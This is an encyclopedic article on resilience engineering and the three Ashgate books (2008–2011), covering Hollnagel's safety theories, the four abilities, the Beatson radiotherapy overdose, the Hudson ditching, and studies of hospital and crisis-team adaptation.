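# Resilience Engineering in Practice (2011) and the two Resilience Engineering Perspectives volumes (2008, 2009)

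## The three books and the ideas they share

Resilience engineering is an approach to safety that tries to strengthen an organisation's ability to keep working under expected and unexpected conditions. Researchers in safety and human factors (the study of how people work with technology) developed it from 2004 onwards. They started from the idea that success and failure have the same origin. People at work constantly adjust what they do to the time, tools and information they have. These adjustments usually work, but occasionally they combine badly and somebody gets hurt. A safety manager who accepts this has to study ordinary work as well as accidents. Ashgate published three edited books on the approach, in 2008, 2009 and 2011, which moved from discussion among researchers to a guidebook for practitioners.

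### The older view of safety

Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who co-edited all three books, used a conference paper, *From protection to resilience* (Hollnagel, 2008), to describe the usual view of safety, which resilience engineering opposed. In that view, safety is the absence of unacceptable risk, so managers measure it by how few bad things happen. They pursue it by designing out hazards, constraining operations so that nothing starts to go wrong, and putting up barriers to limit the harm if something does. Hollnagel called the assumptions behind this Theory W. Under Theory W, a system is safe because its designers foresaw every contingency, its procedures are complete and correct, and its operators behave as they were taught. Any variation in how people work then looks like a threat, and the remedy is to constrain them more or replace them with machines.

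He objects that writing a complete procedure requires a complete description of the work. That is possible only if the principles of the system are known, the description is short and quick to make, and the system does not change before the description is finished. A bottling line might meet these conditions, but an emergency department will not, so its procedures always have gaps, which the staff fill by interpreting, improvising and correcting. On this second view (Theory Z), this variation keeps the workplace running, and managers should monitor it, reduce it where it threatens to get out of hand and encourage it where it helps.

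Two ideas from this argument recur throughout the books: work as imagined, which is work as managers and procedures describe it, and work as done, which is work as people carry it out. Nemeth (2008), in *Resilience Engineering Perspectives, Volume 1*, mentioned a Brazilian nuclear power plant whose managers did not know how the control room operated until researchers watched the operators and wrote up what they saw. When the gap between the two is wide, the people who allocate staff and money plan for work that differs from the work people actually do. This makes the system brittle, meaning that it tends to fail suddenly when demands exceed the limits it was built for.

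The other idea is the trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness. Time and resources are finite, so nobody can take all the care the rules require and still keep to the schedule. For example, a pharmacist with a queue at the counter reads a familiar prescription once instead of twice. This decision is sensible on nearly every day, but occasionally the same decision lets an error through.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who had co-edited the field's first book with Hollnagel, disputed his account of the older view. In *Safety III* (2020), she wrote that conventional practice as he described it, which he had by then relabelled Safety-I, bears almost no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least seventy years. Her criticism partly applies to Theory W as well. Hollnagel presented Theory W as an idealised position, and he agreed that hardware safety must be designed in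 ahead of time. His contrast is more convincing as a warning against treating people like components than as a history of the safety profession.

### From a symposium to a guidebook

In October 2004, fourteen senior researchers met at Söderköping in Sweden. They wanted ways to detect an organisation's drift towards failure before a breakdown, to chart how actual operations differ from what managers imagine, and to keep testing beliefs about risk even when everything looks safe. The book that followed, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts* (Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson, 2006), was a book of concepts. Its main claim was that people must adapt to cope with a complex world, and that failure results from these adaptations, which are always approximate because time and resources are limited.

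A second symposium, held at Juan-les-Pins in France in November 2006, drew eighty participants, including practitioners. The 2008 volume, *Remaining Sensitive to the Possibility of Failure*, grew out of its papers. It has twenty-one chapters and is not divided into parts. The early chapters deal with measurement, rules and procedures, risk analysis, and the difference between resilience and robustness. The last six examine a radiotherapy accident at the Beatson Oncology Centre in Scotland. The book is exploratory. Nemeth, who summarised the discussions at Juan-les-Pins, listed questions, including whether a resilient system is a safe one, and remarked that the wider attendance had made the debate less sharp.

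*Resilience Engineering Perspectives, Volume 2: Preparation and Restoration* followed in 2009 and was the first volume in the series that did not come out of a symposium. Its editors brought in authors from public policy and management research and arranged the chapters in four parts: policy and organisation, models and measures, elements and traits, and applications. The title refers to what an organisation does before and after a crisis. In the opening chapter, Nemeth (2009) pointed out that restoration is harder to do thoughtfully than preparation, because it happens amid disorder and under pressure to move on, while people who might be explaining the event are shifting the blame for it.

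The next book follows the plan Hollnagel set out in the sixth chapter of that volume. *Resilience Engineering in Practice* (2011), edited by Hollnagel, Pariès, Woods and Wreathall, is a guidebook arranged by four abilities: responding, monitoring, anticipating and learning. Each part opens with an essay by one of the editors, followed by cases. These include the airliner that ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, anaesthetists' decisions, power plant maintenance, the planning of railway engineering work, and incident reporting in hospitals and aviation. An epilogue presents Hollnagel's Resilience Analysis Grid, which consists of sets of questions for rating the four abilities. The publisher addressed the book to readers "more interested in solutions than in research", whereas the 2008 volume had posed open questions. In June 2011 the new Resilience Engineering Association held its first general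 assembly at the fourth symposium.

### How the definition of resilience changed

In 2006 resilience meant an organisation's ability to keep or regain a dynamically stable state, so that it could carry on after a major mishap or under continuous stress. Hollnagel (2009), in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering*, proposed a working definition that dropped the stable state. A resilient system adjusts its functioning before, during or after changes and disturbances, so that it keeps doing its job after something has gone badly wrong and "in the presence of continuous stresses". Hollnagel (2011), in *Epilogue*, kept the first half of this definition almost word for word but changed the ending to say that the system can sustain required operations "under both expected and unexpected conditions".

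The new ending changes what counts as evidence of resilience. Under the 2009 wording, an observer can see resilience only when there is trouble, so an airline with no mishaps or visible strain can't be judged. Under the 2011 wording, uneventful operation counts too. This fits the guidebook's *Prologue*, where Hollnagel defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions and concludes that things that go right deserve as much study as things that go wrong. It also fits his view that resilience is something a system does rather than something it has, and so can't be measured by counting accidents.

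The 2009 definition could be roughly tested by asking whether an organisation went on performing after something bad happened. The drawback of the 2011 definition is that it is hard to name any competence in a well-run organisation that would fall outside resilience. A chapter in the 2006 book had already raised this difficulty, as Bergström, van Winsen and Henriqson (2015) recall in *On the rationale of resilience in the domain of safety*. The chapter argued that safety people want to prevent accidents and not merely survive them, so resilience is of little interest to them if it means survival. If it also covers avoiding accidents, the field already has words for that, such as high reliability or a good safety culture.

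Hollnagel continued to widen the term in *Resilience Engineering*, an essay on his own website, where he adds opportunities to the changes and disturbances a system should adjust to. He argues that an organisation that cannot use an opportunity is not much better off in the long run than one that cannot handle a threat. He says the eventual aim is to separate resilience from safety altogether. The three books had not gone that far, and their cases are mostly about safety.

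### The four abilities

Hollnagel had set out the four abilities by April 2008. He also calls them cornerstones and, in later work, potentials. An ordinary school can illustrate them.

Responding means knowing what to do when something happens, either by using a prepared response or by adjusting normal work. Suppose two teachers call in sick on the same morning, and the school's plan is to merge their classes in the hall. An exam is being held there, so the deputy head uses the library instead. Hollnagel argues that prepared responses are not enough because real situations often differ from the ones planners expected.

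Monitoring means knowing what to look for, namely anything inside the organisation or around it that could become a threat in the near term. The school secretary watches staff absences and notices that finding a substitute takes more telephone calls each week. Hollnagel adds that somebody should reconsider from time to time what the organisation watches, because habit narrows the range.

Anticipating means looking further ahead, to developments, threats and opportunities that do not yet show up in daily figures. The head reads that a housing estate will open nearby in two years and asks where another sixty children would sit. Unlike the other abilities, anticipating carries the risk that the forecast may be wrong and the preparation wasted. Waiting for certainty is also risky, because the response may then have to be larger.

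Learning means knowing what has happened and drawing the right lessons from both successes and failures. After the morning of the two absences, the staff ask why the library worked and rewrite the plan. ARPANSA, the Australian radiation regulator, has adopted the four abilities in its guidance. It suggests that licence holders ask themselves whether they build lessons into their day-to-day procedures.

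The abilities depend on one another. According to Hollnagel, an organisation that only monitors and responds may survive for a time, but events will always surprise it, and he does not regard it as really resilient. Learning corrects what an organisation monitors and how it responds, and anticipation lets it prepare before there is anything to respond to.

In *Resilience Engineering*, a review of the field's first twenty years, Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025) note that by Hollnagel's own account the model of four potentials rests on pragmatic reasoning, not empirical data, and that he later thought it needed additions, among them the potentials to plan and to communicate. The definitions are also inconsistent. *Resilience times four*, an otherwise enthusiastic blog review of the guidebook's prologue, points out that anticipating includes opportunities while monitoring covers only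 threats. It seems fair to treat the four as a sensible checklist that gives practitioners somewhere to start, but nobody had shown that an organisation strong in all four has fewer accidents.

### Aircraft carriers and hospitals

The people who suspected that resilience was a new word for an old idea were mainly those who knew the research on high-reliability organisations. These are organisations that could have failed catastrophically many times but did not. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying them in the 1980s, looking at air traffic control, electricity grids and the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers.

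In the 2009 volume, Nemeth compared aircraft carriers with hospitals to argue that resilience is different from high reliability. A carrier's crew trains continually, rotates jobs, and keeps spare equipment and people who can do more than one task. Naval commanders have years of operational experience, whereas hospital managers typically have no clinical background. A powerful doctor who brings in enough revenue can ignore common practices. Cost limits keep hospitals running at or near capacity, leaving little room for redundancy or intensive training. A navy can stand down to deal with a serious safety problem, but "healthcare never stands down". Since demand for care is also uncertain and changeable, Nemeth concluded that hospitals need systems that can adapt, rather than the consistently repeatable systems that high reliability offers.

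He cautioned that clinicians cannot be the only source of resilience in hospitals, although most of it has come from them, as when emergency staff absorbed surges of patients with no extra capacity. Management, equipment and information technology have to contribute adaptive capacity as well. Researchers do not seem to have acted on this caution. Bergström and colleagues reviewed 61 journal papers on resilience and safety published up to the end of 2014 and found that the one who must be resilient is typically an individual, whether at the front line or in management.

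Nemeth's comparison shows that a hospital cannot simply copy a carrier's methods, but it is weaker evidence that resilience differs from what the carrier already has. In his own summary of the Berkeley study, the crew's structures shift over time to suit varying circumstances, which is a form of adaptation. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick and his colleagues list a commitment to resilience among the five habits of effective high-reliability organisations. Hopkins, in *Issues in safety science*, found it hard to see where resilience engineering goes beyond high-reliability theory, though he also criticised that theory because he thought it impossible to identify a real organisation on which to test it. Some resilience engineers have since moved to a similar position. Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022), in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, describe resilience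 engineering as "a kind of action agenda" for high-reliability research, and both Dekker and Woods had edited books in the series.

Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019) argue in *HRO and RE* that high-reliability research and resilience engineering differ in what they study. High-reliability researchers start from organisations with exceptional records and ask what others should imitate. Resilience engineers observe normal work before its outcome is known, and say little about error. The two schools overlap heavily in subject matter and differ in emphasis, and the evidence probably doesn't support a sharper distinction.

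The same article describes a case that bears directly on Nemeth's argument. The leaders of a paediatric intensive care unit tried to apply high-reliability ideas by giving bedside nurses more authority to make decisions and training them for it. Mortality fell during the redesign and very few nurses left. But the leaders had to keep shielding the arrangement from the rest of the hospital, and the unit eventually returned to its old practices. Deaths may have fallen for other reasons, and this is only one unit. Still, the case suggests that high-reliability methods can work in a hospital but are hard to sustain without the protection from outside pressure that a ship has at sea.

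## Analysing an accident: the Beatson radiotherapy overdose

In January 2006 the Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow gave Lisa Norris, a fifteen-year-old with a rare brain tumour, far more radiation than her doctors had prescribed. The last six chapters of *Resilience Engineering Perspectives, Volume 1* are about this accident. Three of them (by Wreathall; Cook, Nemeth and Dekker; and Le Bot) analyse the event as a whole. The other three examine one question each: whether the centre had tested its new software, whether its staff could catch one another's mistakes, and whether official investigations help anyone to learn. A government inspector had already reported on the accident, so readers can compare an ordinary inquiry with the kind that resilience engineers would prefer.

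### The arithmetic of the overdose

Radiotherapy staff measure a patient's absorbed dose in gray and divide a course of treatment into daily sessions. They set the machine in monitor units, which measure how much radiation it puts out. Planners calculate how many monitor units will deliver the prescribed dose, and radiographers operate the machine.

Until May 2005, the Beatson's planners used software to calculate how many monitor units would deliver one gray, and staff then multiplied the result by the patient's daily dose. That month the centre upgraded the software and began passing data between its modules electronically, because copying figures by hand leads to mistakes. For most patients, planners now entered the full daily dose, so nobody had to scale the result afterwards. Plans covering the whole brain and spine, which were complicated and came up only about six times a year, were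 an exception. For these, staff still copied figures on to a paper form and radiographers still multiplied the monitor units by the daily dose.

Mijnheer's *Case histories of radiotherapy accidents & clinical consequences* describes what happened to Norris's plan. The planner let the software calculate for the full daily dose to the head, 1.67 gray, as it now did for other patients. The form needed a figure for 1 gray, so the one entered was 67% too high. According to Science 2.0's *Glasgow radiotherapy accident, 2006*, it was 91 monitor units per gray and should have been 54. More senior planners checked the plan and did not notice the error. The radiographer then multiplied 91 by the prescribed daily dose of 1.75 gray and got 159 monitor units instead of 94.5. Each session delivered about 2.92 gray (1.67 × 1.75).

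Official sources put the overdose at 58%, but accounts disagree about the intended dose and the number of overdoses. Ten years after the case, the inspector, Arthur Johnston, gave the intended dose as 30 gray in the Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment*. Science 2.0 reports twenty planned sessions of 1.75 gray, a total of 35 gray. 4NI's *Teenager in radiation overdose blunder* reports seventeen overdoses, while Mijnheer reports nineteen.

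The 58% figure fits only nineteen sessions and a planned dose of 35 gray. Nineteen sessions of 2.92 gray come to 55.5 gray, which is 58% more than 35 but 85% more than 30, and seventeen sessions do not produce 58% with either planned dose. The dates also fit, because there were exactly nineteen weekdays from 5 January, when the treatment began, to 31 January, when Norris had her last session. The 58% therefore compares the dose she received with the dose planned for all twenty sessions. In nineteen sessions she should have received about 33 gray, so she received 67% more than planned up to that point.

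The centre abandoned a second course, which would have targeted the tumour itself. Norris died that October, aged sixteen. STV News' *Cancer patient given double the radiation dose required* reports that the overdose was not found to be the cause of her death, and Mijnheer thinks the cancer had probably come back.

### The four plans that did no harm

The Beatson prepared five plans of this type between the upgrade and the discovery of the error. Epstein (2010) goes through all five in *Resilience Needed, or Just Good Old Testing?*, his own version of his chapter.

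In August 2005 the planner did not enter the prescribed dose into the software. This went against the new procedure and, on Epstein's reading, helped keep the patient safe. In November the planner did enter it, but the daily dose happened to be one gray, so scaling made no difference. Norris's plan followed in December.

The fourth plan, in January 2006, went to a senior planner who had never done this kind of plan and did not know that the procedures had changed. While copying the figures across, he saw that the software's printout was based on 175 centigray (1.75 gray) and the form on 100, and he recalculated. Epstein suggests that his unfamiliarity helped, because he was not working from habit.

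In February the planner who had prepared Norris's plan made the same mistake again. This time a radiographer asked why the printout carried the status "Rejected". Epstein guesses that planners used this label to stop the software from sending the plan on electronically, a use its developers had not intended. A senior planner rechecked the plan to answer the question and found the error. Staff identified the mistake in Norris's treatment the same day, 1 February.

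Resilience engineering's central claim is that success and failure come from the same adjustments, and these plans illustrate it better than the accident alone does. A departure from procedure protected one patient, and an improvised use of a label led to the discovery. The January plan is the most troubling of the five because a planner recognised and avoided the trap in the same month that Norris was being overdosed, but his correction prompted nobody to recheck Norris's plan.

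### What the inspector had already found

The Scottish Executive's *Unintended overexposure of patient Lisa Norris during radiotherapy treatment* (2006) is the inspector's report. *Unintended Exposure of Patient Lisa Norris During Radiotherapy Treatment* (2010), an entry on the American patient-safety site PSNet, lists contributing factors including an inexperienced member of staff, gaps in supervision, double-checks that did not work, and changes to the system that did not match training and documentation.

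The Beatson case is a poor example for resilience engineers who say that investigators stop at human error, because the blame did not fall only on one careless planner. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Towards Safer Radiotherapy* describes an unnamed centre whose details match the Beatson's. It gives the underlying cause as a new planning process that changed the calculation for most treatments but not for highly complex ones, a difference some staff did not know about. It lists inadequate staffing, poor management and unclear accountability among the contributory factors. Johnston himself later blamed a "combination of failures" in the centre's quality system.

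A better complaint is that the findings are familiar. The Royal College also summarises two British accidents from the late 1980s and early 1990s. In one, staff calibrated a new radiation source wrongly and overdosed 207 patients. In the other, 1,094 patients received too little radiation because staff misunderstood the planning software. Both summaries list understaffing and unclear management, and the second adds a lack of training in new ways of working. Either these problems persisted for fifteen years, or investigators brought the same list of headings to each accident, or both. Whichever is true, a hospital that reads "improve training and supervision" learns little about which of its hundreds of tasks is the dangerous one.

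### Would testing have been enough?

Epstein argues that the Beatson skipped the most elementary precaution, which was to try the upgraded system on practice cases before using it on patients. He does not see the Beatson as a resilient organisation surprised by a new threat, which makes his chapter unusual in a book about resilience.

Epstein supports this with a rough calculation. He starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, then adds twelve plans from before the upgrade, with no known errors, and the five from after it, four of which he counts as failures. With that starting point, the estimated rate is the number of failures plus one, divided by the number of plans plus two. This gives 5 out of 19, or about 26% per plan, which means roughly one failure a year at four to six plans a year. At that rate, ten practice plans would have had about a 95% chance of exposing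 the problem, and he proposes a hundred.

The 26% figure is less reliable than it looks, because it mixes plans made under two different procedures and counts August and November as failures although neither led to harm. If we count only the two dangerous plans among the five made after the upgrade, the same formula gives 3 out of 7, or 43%. Epstein also treats his figure as the chance of "an incident like this", but it is the chance of a wrong entry, which somebody may still catch. His main point holds anyway, because by any of these counts the error was common enough for a modest trial to find.

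Testers might not have tried a whole brain and spine plan, because these plans were rare and the centre had left them out of the new way of working. A tester with a list of typical patients could have run a hundred plans without including one. Epstein asks for a broad range of testers, situations and time pressures, which would help, but somebody still has to realise that a change can endanger work that it doesn't alter. The Royal College similarly warns that altering one step of a complex process may have unexpected effects many steps later.

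Epstein also infers that nobody ran such tests, because the inspector's report hardly mentions testing. He may well be right, but he could not ask the staff. The other contributors also relied on a published report, knew the outcome before they started, and did not try their remedies in a working department. Le Bot has since worked with richer material. *The Model of Resilience in Situation* (Le Bot, De la Garza and Baudard, 2018) uses a model developed by watching emergency operations in full-scale simulators, though at nuclear plants rather than hospitals.

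### Why the checks failed

In their chapter, Branlat, Anders, Woods and Patterson ask whether the system allowed for effective cross-checking, in which one person or machine examines and questions the information another is using. This can happen between colleagues, between people at successive steps of a process, or between a person and a computer.

Besides recording that a check failed, a resilience engineer would ask what the checker could have seen. At the Beatson, the number 91 was correct for what the software had been asked to calculate, but the planner copied it onto a form that assumed a different unit. A checker who confirmed that it had been copied accurately would have passed it. Mijnheer adds that the experienced planner who supervised the work also checked it, and he recommends that somebody recalculate the monitor units independently.

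Even that can fail, as a later accident in Edinburgh shows. In 2015 a patient there received twice the intended dose of 20 gray. Two radiographers had arrived at the same wrong answer, and staff did not act on a software warning that their figures were 100% too high. In the Scottish Government inquiry, Johnston asked why the second radiographer had repeated the first one's error and why nobody had reconsidered after the warning. An investigator following the chapter on cross-checking would ask the same questions, so at least one official inspector was asking them by then.

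Research on medicines gives another reason not to rely on extra signatures. The consultancy Human Reliability summarises a study by Westbrook and colleagues (2021) in which nurses did over 90% of the double-checks their hospital required, but checked truly independently in only 1% of cases. Compulsory double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors. When nurses chose to double-check a medicine that did not require it, there was a small but significant reduction in errors. Giving a drug is a different task from planning radiotherapy, but the result suggests that a check works when the checker has a reason to be curious, as was roughly the case when the Beatson's error came to light.

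The Royal College recommended a more mechanical safeguard, in vivo dosimetry, which uses detectors to measure the radiation actually delivered. It wanted centres to do this for most patients at the start of treatment. Detectors work whether or not anyone understands the form, so they could have revealed Norris's overdose in the first few days. In vivo dosimetry was probably the most useful proposal for this accident, although resilience engineers tend to regard conventional barriers of this kind as insufficient.

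### Do investigations get in the way of learning?

Hollnagel called his chapter *Investigations as an impediment to learning*, and he has kept up this criticism. In *The imperfections of accident analysis*, Hollnagel and Macleod argue that nobody can understand what went wrong without first knowing how people do the work and why it usually goes right. In a white paper (2015), NHS England asks health care investigators to learn this first, under the name Safety-II, Hollnagel's later term for making sure that as many things as possible go right.

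For the Beatson, this would mean asking how planners normally coped with two conventions at once, who knew that the old form still expected a figure per gray, and how they remembered. The answers might have led to a redesigned form with the unit printed beside the box, whereas a finding of inexperience leads to more training.

But the Beatson case doesn't fit well with the claim that investigations impede learning. Epstein cites the inspector's report for each of the four harmless plans. The inspector had collected evidence about work that went well, including the August departure from procedure and the January recalculation. Without his investigation, the resilience engineers would have had almost nothing to analyse. The case supports the narrower criticism that an inquiry's recommendations may make poor use of the investigator's findings.

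People outside resilience engineering have also concluded that studying accidents is not enough. In a report on new radiotherapy technologies, the International Commission on Radiological Protection called the lessons of past accidents "necessary but not sufficient" and told hospitals to keep asking what else could go wrong and how likely it was (ICRP, 2009). This is ordinary risk analysis, and Leveson, who rejects Safety-II, points out that radiotherapy departments already use safety engineering successfully on their treatment procedures. A hospital can therefore accept Hollnagel's complaint about investigations without accepting his remedy.

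### What an incident report can capture

Serious harm in radiotherapy is too rare for one hospital to learn much from its own accidents. The Royal College counted 181 reported incidents in Britain between May 2000 and August 2006, affecting 338 patients. Twenty-four of these patients were likely to suffer clinically significant harm, a rate of about 3 per 100,000 courses of treatment. The Beatson gave around 6,500 courses a year, so at that rate it could expect one such case every five years. This is a good reason to pool reports nationally, as the Royal College proposed. Departments in Britain now voluntarily send anonymised reports to a national system, according to UKHSA's *Safer Radiotherapy e-Bulletin #7* (2022).

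A reporting system still depends on what people think is worth reporting. The law at the time required hospitals to report doses much greater than intended, but not doses that were too low. The Royal College's definition of a near miss excludes mistakes in a plan that staff catch during routine checking. The January recalculation was the clearest warning the Beatson had, but it would not have been recorded in an incident database. The planner did exactly what the form required, so the recalculation would not have counted even as a mistake.

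Willingness to report matters as well. The journalist Paul Thornton wrote that the Beatson's managers said they had fully implemented the inspector's findings, but admitted they would have dealt with a later case internally if the member of staff had not decided to leave. In *Why do healthcare organisations struggle to learn from experience?*, Sujan, Huang and Braithwaite (2016) write that health services more widely invest heavily in learning from adverse events but still find it hard to turn the results into action.

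The alternative is to watch normal work directly, as has been done in air traffic control. EUROCONTROL's *Learning from Everyday Work* (2020), an issue of the European air traffic agency's safety magazine, describes how the Spanish provider ENAIRE monitors normal operations. Controllers handle similar traffic all day, so an observer soon sees a useful sample. An observer at the Beatson would have had to be present for one of about six plans a year, and to recognise that the whole department needed to know about a planner's hesitation over a unit of measurement.

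## Preparing an organisation to respond, monitor and anticipate

Unlike an accident investigator, a manager preparing for trouble does not know what form it will take, but still has to decide how much to spend on procedures, training and spare staff. In the 2009 volume, Nijhof and Dekker described how organisations prepare people for emergencies by rehearsing a few predictable scenarios, whereas in a real emergency people often recover by departing from the protocol and using knowledge and skills that it left out. Such preparation helps, but it cannot secure recovery on its own. A flight-deck checklist, for example, helps pilots under time pressure know what to do first, how to divide the work and what the other will check, but it is inadequate when the symptoms match no checklist.

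### The Hudson ditching

In the guidebook by Hollnagel and colleagues, co-editor Jean Pariès examines the book's best-known case, US Airways Flight 1549. On 15 January 2009 the airliner hit birds and lost power in both engines. The crew ditched it in the Hudson River in New York, and everyone aboard survived. Pariès shows that much of what newspapers called a miracle was the result of people's preparation.

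The aviation industry has several successive defences against bird strikes. It tries to keep them rare, and it builds aircraft and engines to withstand some strikes without damage. If both engines fail anyway, the aircraft's design lets the crew keep some control of the flight path, and they have a procedure to follow. The last defence is to land on open ground or water with as little damage as possible and get the passengers out, which this crew had trained for.

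Pariès describes each move from one defence to the next as a tactical retreat, in which the crew gives something up to save what it still can. At each stage, the situation becomes less probable and harder to control, and decisions become harder to reverse. The captain decided not to return to an airport because he would have had no way out if he had turned back and misjudged the distance. The prepared instructions also become less specific at each stage, from detailed steps to general goals. Managers elsewhere could copy this by writing exact procedures for likely events and only priorities for very unlikely ones.

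More controversially, Pariès suggests an "irony of resilience": as planners try to foresee every event and fix the response in advance, operators lose the skills they need for events the plans don't cover. The industry as a whole had expected a double engine failure, but the event is so rare in any one pilot's career that it took this crew completely by surprise. Pariès thinks crews can train for surprise, but that current simulator sessions do not reproduce the shock and confusion of a real one. He suspects this is partly because the industry assumes that procedures can fully specify how to fly.

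The Hudson case shows that layers of preparation helped, though it is a single flight on which everyone survived, and Pariès knows of only one earlier ditching of a passenger jet without deaths, on the River Neva in 1963. The crew had trained under the system he criticises and coped very well, so the case does not show that planning erodes skill. He later returned to the question in a literature review for the Swedish nuclear regulator, *Human capability to cope with unexpected events*, in which Paries and Somvang (2017) write that the more people train to follow set patterns in anticipated situations, the more an unexpected one may destabilise them.

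### When anaesthetists call a colleague

In the guidebook, Cuvelier and Falzon study improvisation in a more ordinary setting. They asked French anaesthetists who treat children about critical events during operations. Before each operation, an anaesthetist imagines a range of things that might go wrong and prepares for them. If one of them happens, the anaesthetist is surprised only by the timing. Cuvelier and Falzon call an event outside this range an "unthought-of situation". Most of these situations came from equipment failures or problems working with the surgical team.

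In nine of the thirteen unthought-of situations, the anaesthetists called colleagues for help. Cuvelier and Falzon treat the call as a visible sign that the doctor has accepted that the situation is no longer under control. They consider this acceptance the core of resilience, because a doctor who does not accept it carries on with a plan that no longer fits. The sample is tiny, and the count does not show whether calling helped the patients. But it does give managers a practical reason to check whether a colleague is free to come when an anaesthetist calls.

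Cuvelier and Falzon then studied how anaesthetists plan. In *Resilience As Resource-based Design Of Anticipated Situations*, they gave twenty anaesthetists at two hospitals the same two cases on paper and asked them to think aloud. One was a routine hernia operation on a six-month-old born prematurely, and the other was an operation on the fused fingers of a two-year-old with a rare disease. The doctors did not agree on one correct technique, and most kept several options open. In the routine case they mentioned risks to the patient 60 times and their own or their team's resources 28 times. In the rare case they mentioned risks 38 times and resources 32 times, so resources rose from about a third of the reasons to nearly half. Some chose a technique because the colleague likely to give the anaesthetic had mastered it.

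This complicates the choice between planning and improvising, because these doctors were planning around what their colleagues could do. If a hospital imposed one standard technique, some doctors might have to use a method they knew less well. Two paper cases aren't enough to show whether patients would be worse off.

In a third study, teams faced an unforeseen event in a simulator that reproduced a child's bodily functions. Cuvelier (2012), in *Da gestão de riscos à gestão dos recursos da atividade*, a summary of her doctoral thesis, describes three ways the teams responded. "Determined" teams stabilised the child, then quickly brought the longer-term risks under control. "Cautious" teams also succeeded, but waited more than five minutes between the two steps while the child was stable. "Overwhelmed" teams took more than nine minutes to stabilise the child, and a real child would have died.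 The successful teams kept misunderstandings from accumulating and adapted to how much their colleagues could take in. *Managing unforeseen events in anesthesia*, a paper on simulations of this kind, describes the problem as a trade-off that the whole team makes between understanding and acting. The cautious teams' success suggests that emergency drills should not be graded by speed alone.

### Training people for surprise

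In their guidebook chapter, *Training Organisational Resilience in escalating Situations*, Bergström, Dahlström and colleagues think that improvisation can be taught. They object that dangerous industries rely too much on emergency procedures and highly realistic simulators, and propose training general skills instead, such as constantly checking whether the team's organisation still suits the situation. They also give guidelines for designing scenarios that exercise these skills. They tried such a programme on Swedish fire safety engineers training to become incident commanders in the rescue services. Pariès writes in his introduction that the experiment showed potential benefits, though this is a modest result from one class of trainees.

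A related experiment, separate from the one in the chapter, shows what such training would have to correct. In *Team Coordination in Escalating Situations*, Bergström, Dahlström and colleagues (2010) had sixteen teams of five to seven people run the bridge of a simulated cruise ship during an Atlantic storm. Four teams were fire safety engineers halfway through their course for incident commanders. The others included student pilots, maritime students, professional seafarers and instructors in maritime crisis management. Each team did two sessions of about three hours on consecutive days, with a long discussion after the first. The simulation printed a report on the ship every minute but showed no moving pictures, and the teams wrote their orders on paper forms.

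The future commanders tried to keep every member informed of everything and to decide by consensus. Their roles seemed stable while little was happening, but as reports piled up, sharing them overloaded the team. Teams that kept control had agreed on explicit goals and did not try to pass on every piece of information. In his doctoral thesis, *Escalation*, Bergström (2012) adds that teams coordinated better when they worked on understanding one another's roles and needs than when they made detailed plans.

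The researchers judged the teams from video recordings. Some professional backgrounds were represented by only one team, so differences between professions may be due to chance. The experiment also compared teams with different experience, not trained teams with untrained ones. For a manager, the most useful finding is that keeping everybody fully informed can disable a team in a fast-moving emergency, even though it sounds like good practice.

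*Rule- and Role-Retreat*, another study using a simulated ship, comes closest to testing Pariès's irony. It compared three groups with different amounts of maritime experience. Those with moderate experience did best, because they could combine knowledge of ships with general skills in communicating and deciding. Those with the most experience stuck to the procedures and roles they assumed applied, and did even worse than the novices. Pariès would predict this result. However, a simulated ship may disadvantage experts in ways a real one would not, so the study is not enough to conclude that expertise is harmful in a crisis.

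### Spare capacity in an emergency department

Skill at improvising does not help much in a hospital with no free beds. The 2008 volume included a study of an overloaded emergency department, co-written by David Woods and the emergency physician Robert Wears, who both continued the work. *Colliding Dilemmas*, a paper by Stephens, Woods and colleagues for the 2011 symposium, describes how hospital units protect their "margin of manoeuvre", the spare resources and possible actions that let them absorb new demands.

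Some hospital units protect themselves at the expense of others. One intensive care unit delayed or refused patients from the emergency department until the department had finished laboratory tests or intensive treatment. It may have done so because of a rule requiring one nurse for every patient. An emergency department elsewhere moved admitted patients into ward corridors without asking the wards first. Other departments reorganised their own work. One set up a separate area where a single nurse could watch up to six psychiatric patients, who often waited a long time for a bed.

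Units could also cooperate. One emergency department gave up one of its five treatment areas to house admitted patients, and the wards supplied the nurses. This freed the department's own staff and gave the wards time to find beds. Stephens and colleagues favour this kind of arrangement, but they warn that it takes effort to coordinate. They think managers can discourage it by judging each unit only on its own performance.

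Their evidence consists of observed examples, and they did not compare patients' outcomes under the different strategies. They cite research that critically ill patients do worse when their transfer to intensive care is delayed, but also a study in which moving patients to ward corridors did not harm them. A selfish action by one unit may therefore sometimes be good for patients. *Emergency Department Crowding* uses a simplified computer model, in which a department became more resilient either when it had more access to beds or when staff could cope better with a rising workload. A manager would still need local figures to decide which to pay for.

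### Fixed limits or watching the risk itself

In monitoring, an organisation chooses between setting a limit and watching the danger the limit is meant to control. The guidebook's main example is fatigue. Regulators have traditionally limited how long airline crews may fly or be on duty, and required minimum periods of rest. Cabon, Deharvengt and colleagues object in *From Flight Time Limitations to Fatigue Risk Management Systems* that such rules are rigid and often miss much of what makes people tired. A simple ten-hour limit would treat a pilot who started at nine in the morning after a night at home the same as one who started at three after crossing several time zones.

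The alternative is a fatigue risk management system, in which the airline gathers information about how tired its crews are and uses it to adjust their schedules. Cabon's *Des approches prescriptives aux systèmes de gestion du risque fatigue* later made a similar case about irregular working hours in industry, services and transport generally.

Regulators have accepted the idea but kept the duty limits. *Fatigue Management Approaches*, a page from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describes two methods. A company can comply with the state's duty limits and manage fatigue through its general safety system, or it can run a state-approved fatigue risk management system. In Europe, legal limits and operators' own fatigue management work together, according to EASA's *Fatigue Risk Management*.

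Critics question airlines' motives for using these systems and regulators' ability to oversee them. Bourgeois-Bougrine (2020) argues in *The illusion of aircrews' fatigue risk control* that in Europe's competitive airline market the systems help companies use their crews more flexibly, through exemptions from the limits. FlightGlobal reported a warning at an ICAO seminar that national authorities would lack the resources to oversee the systems if many airlines adopted them. Nico Voorbach of the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told the seminar that companies could abuse both methods. He wanted the limits to be cautious because regulators would judge the newer systems against them.

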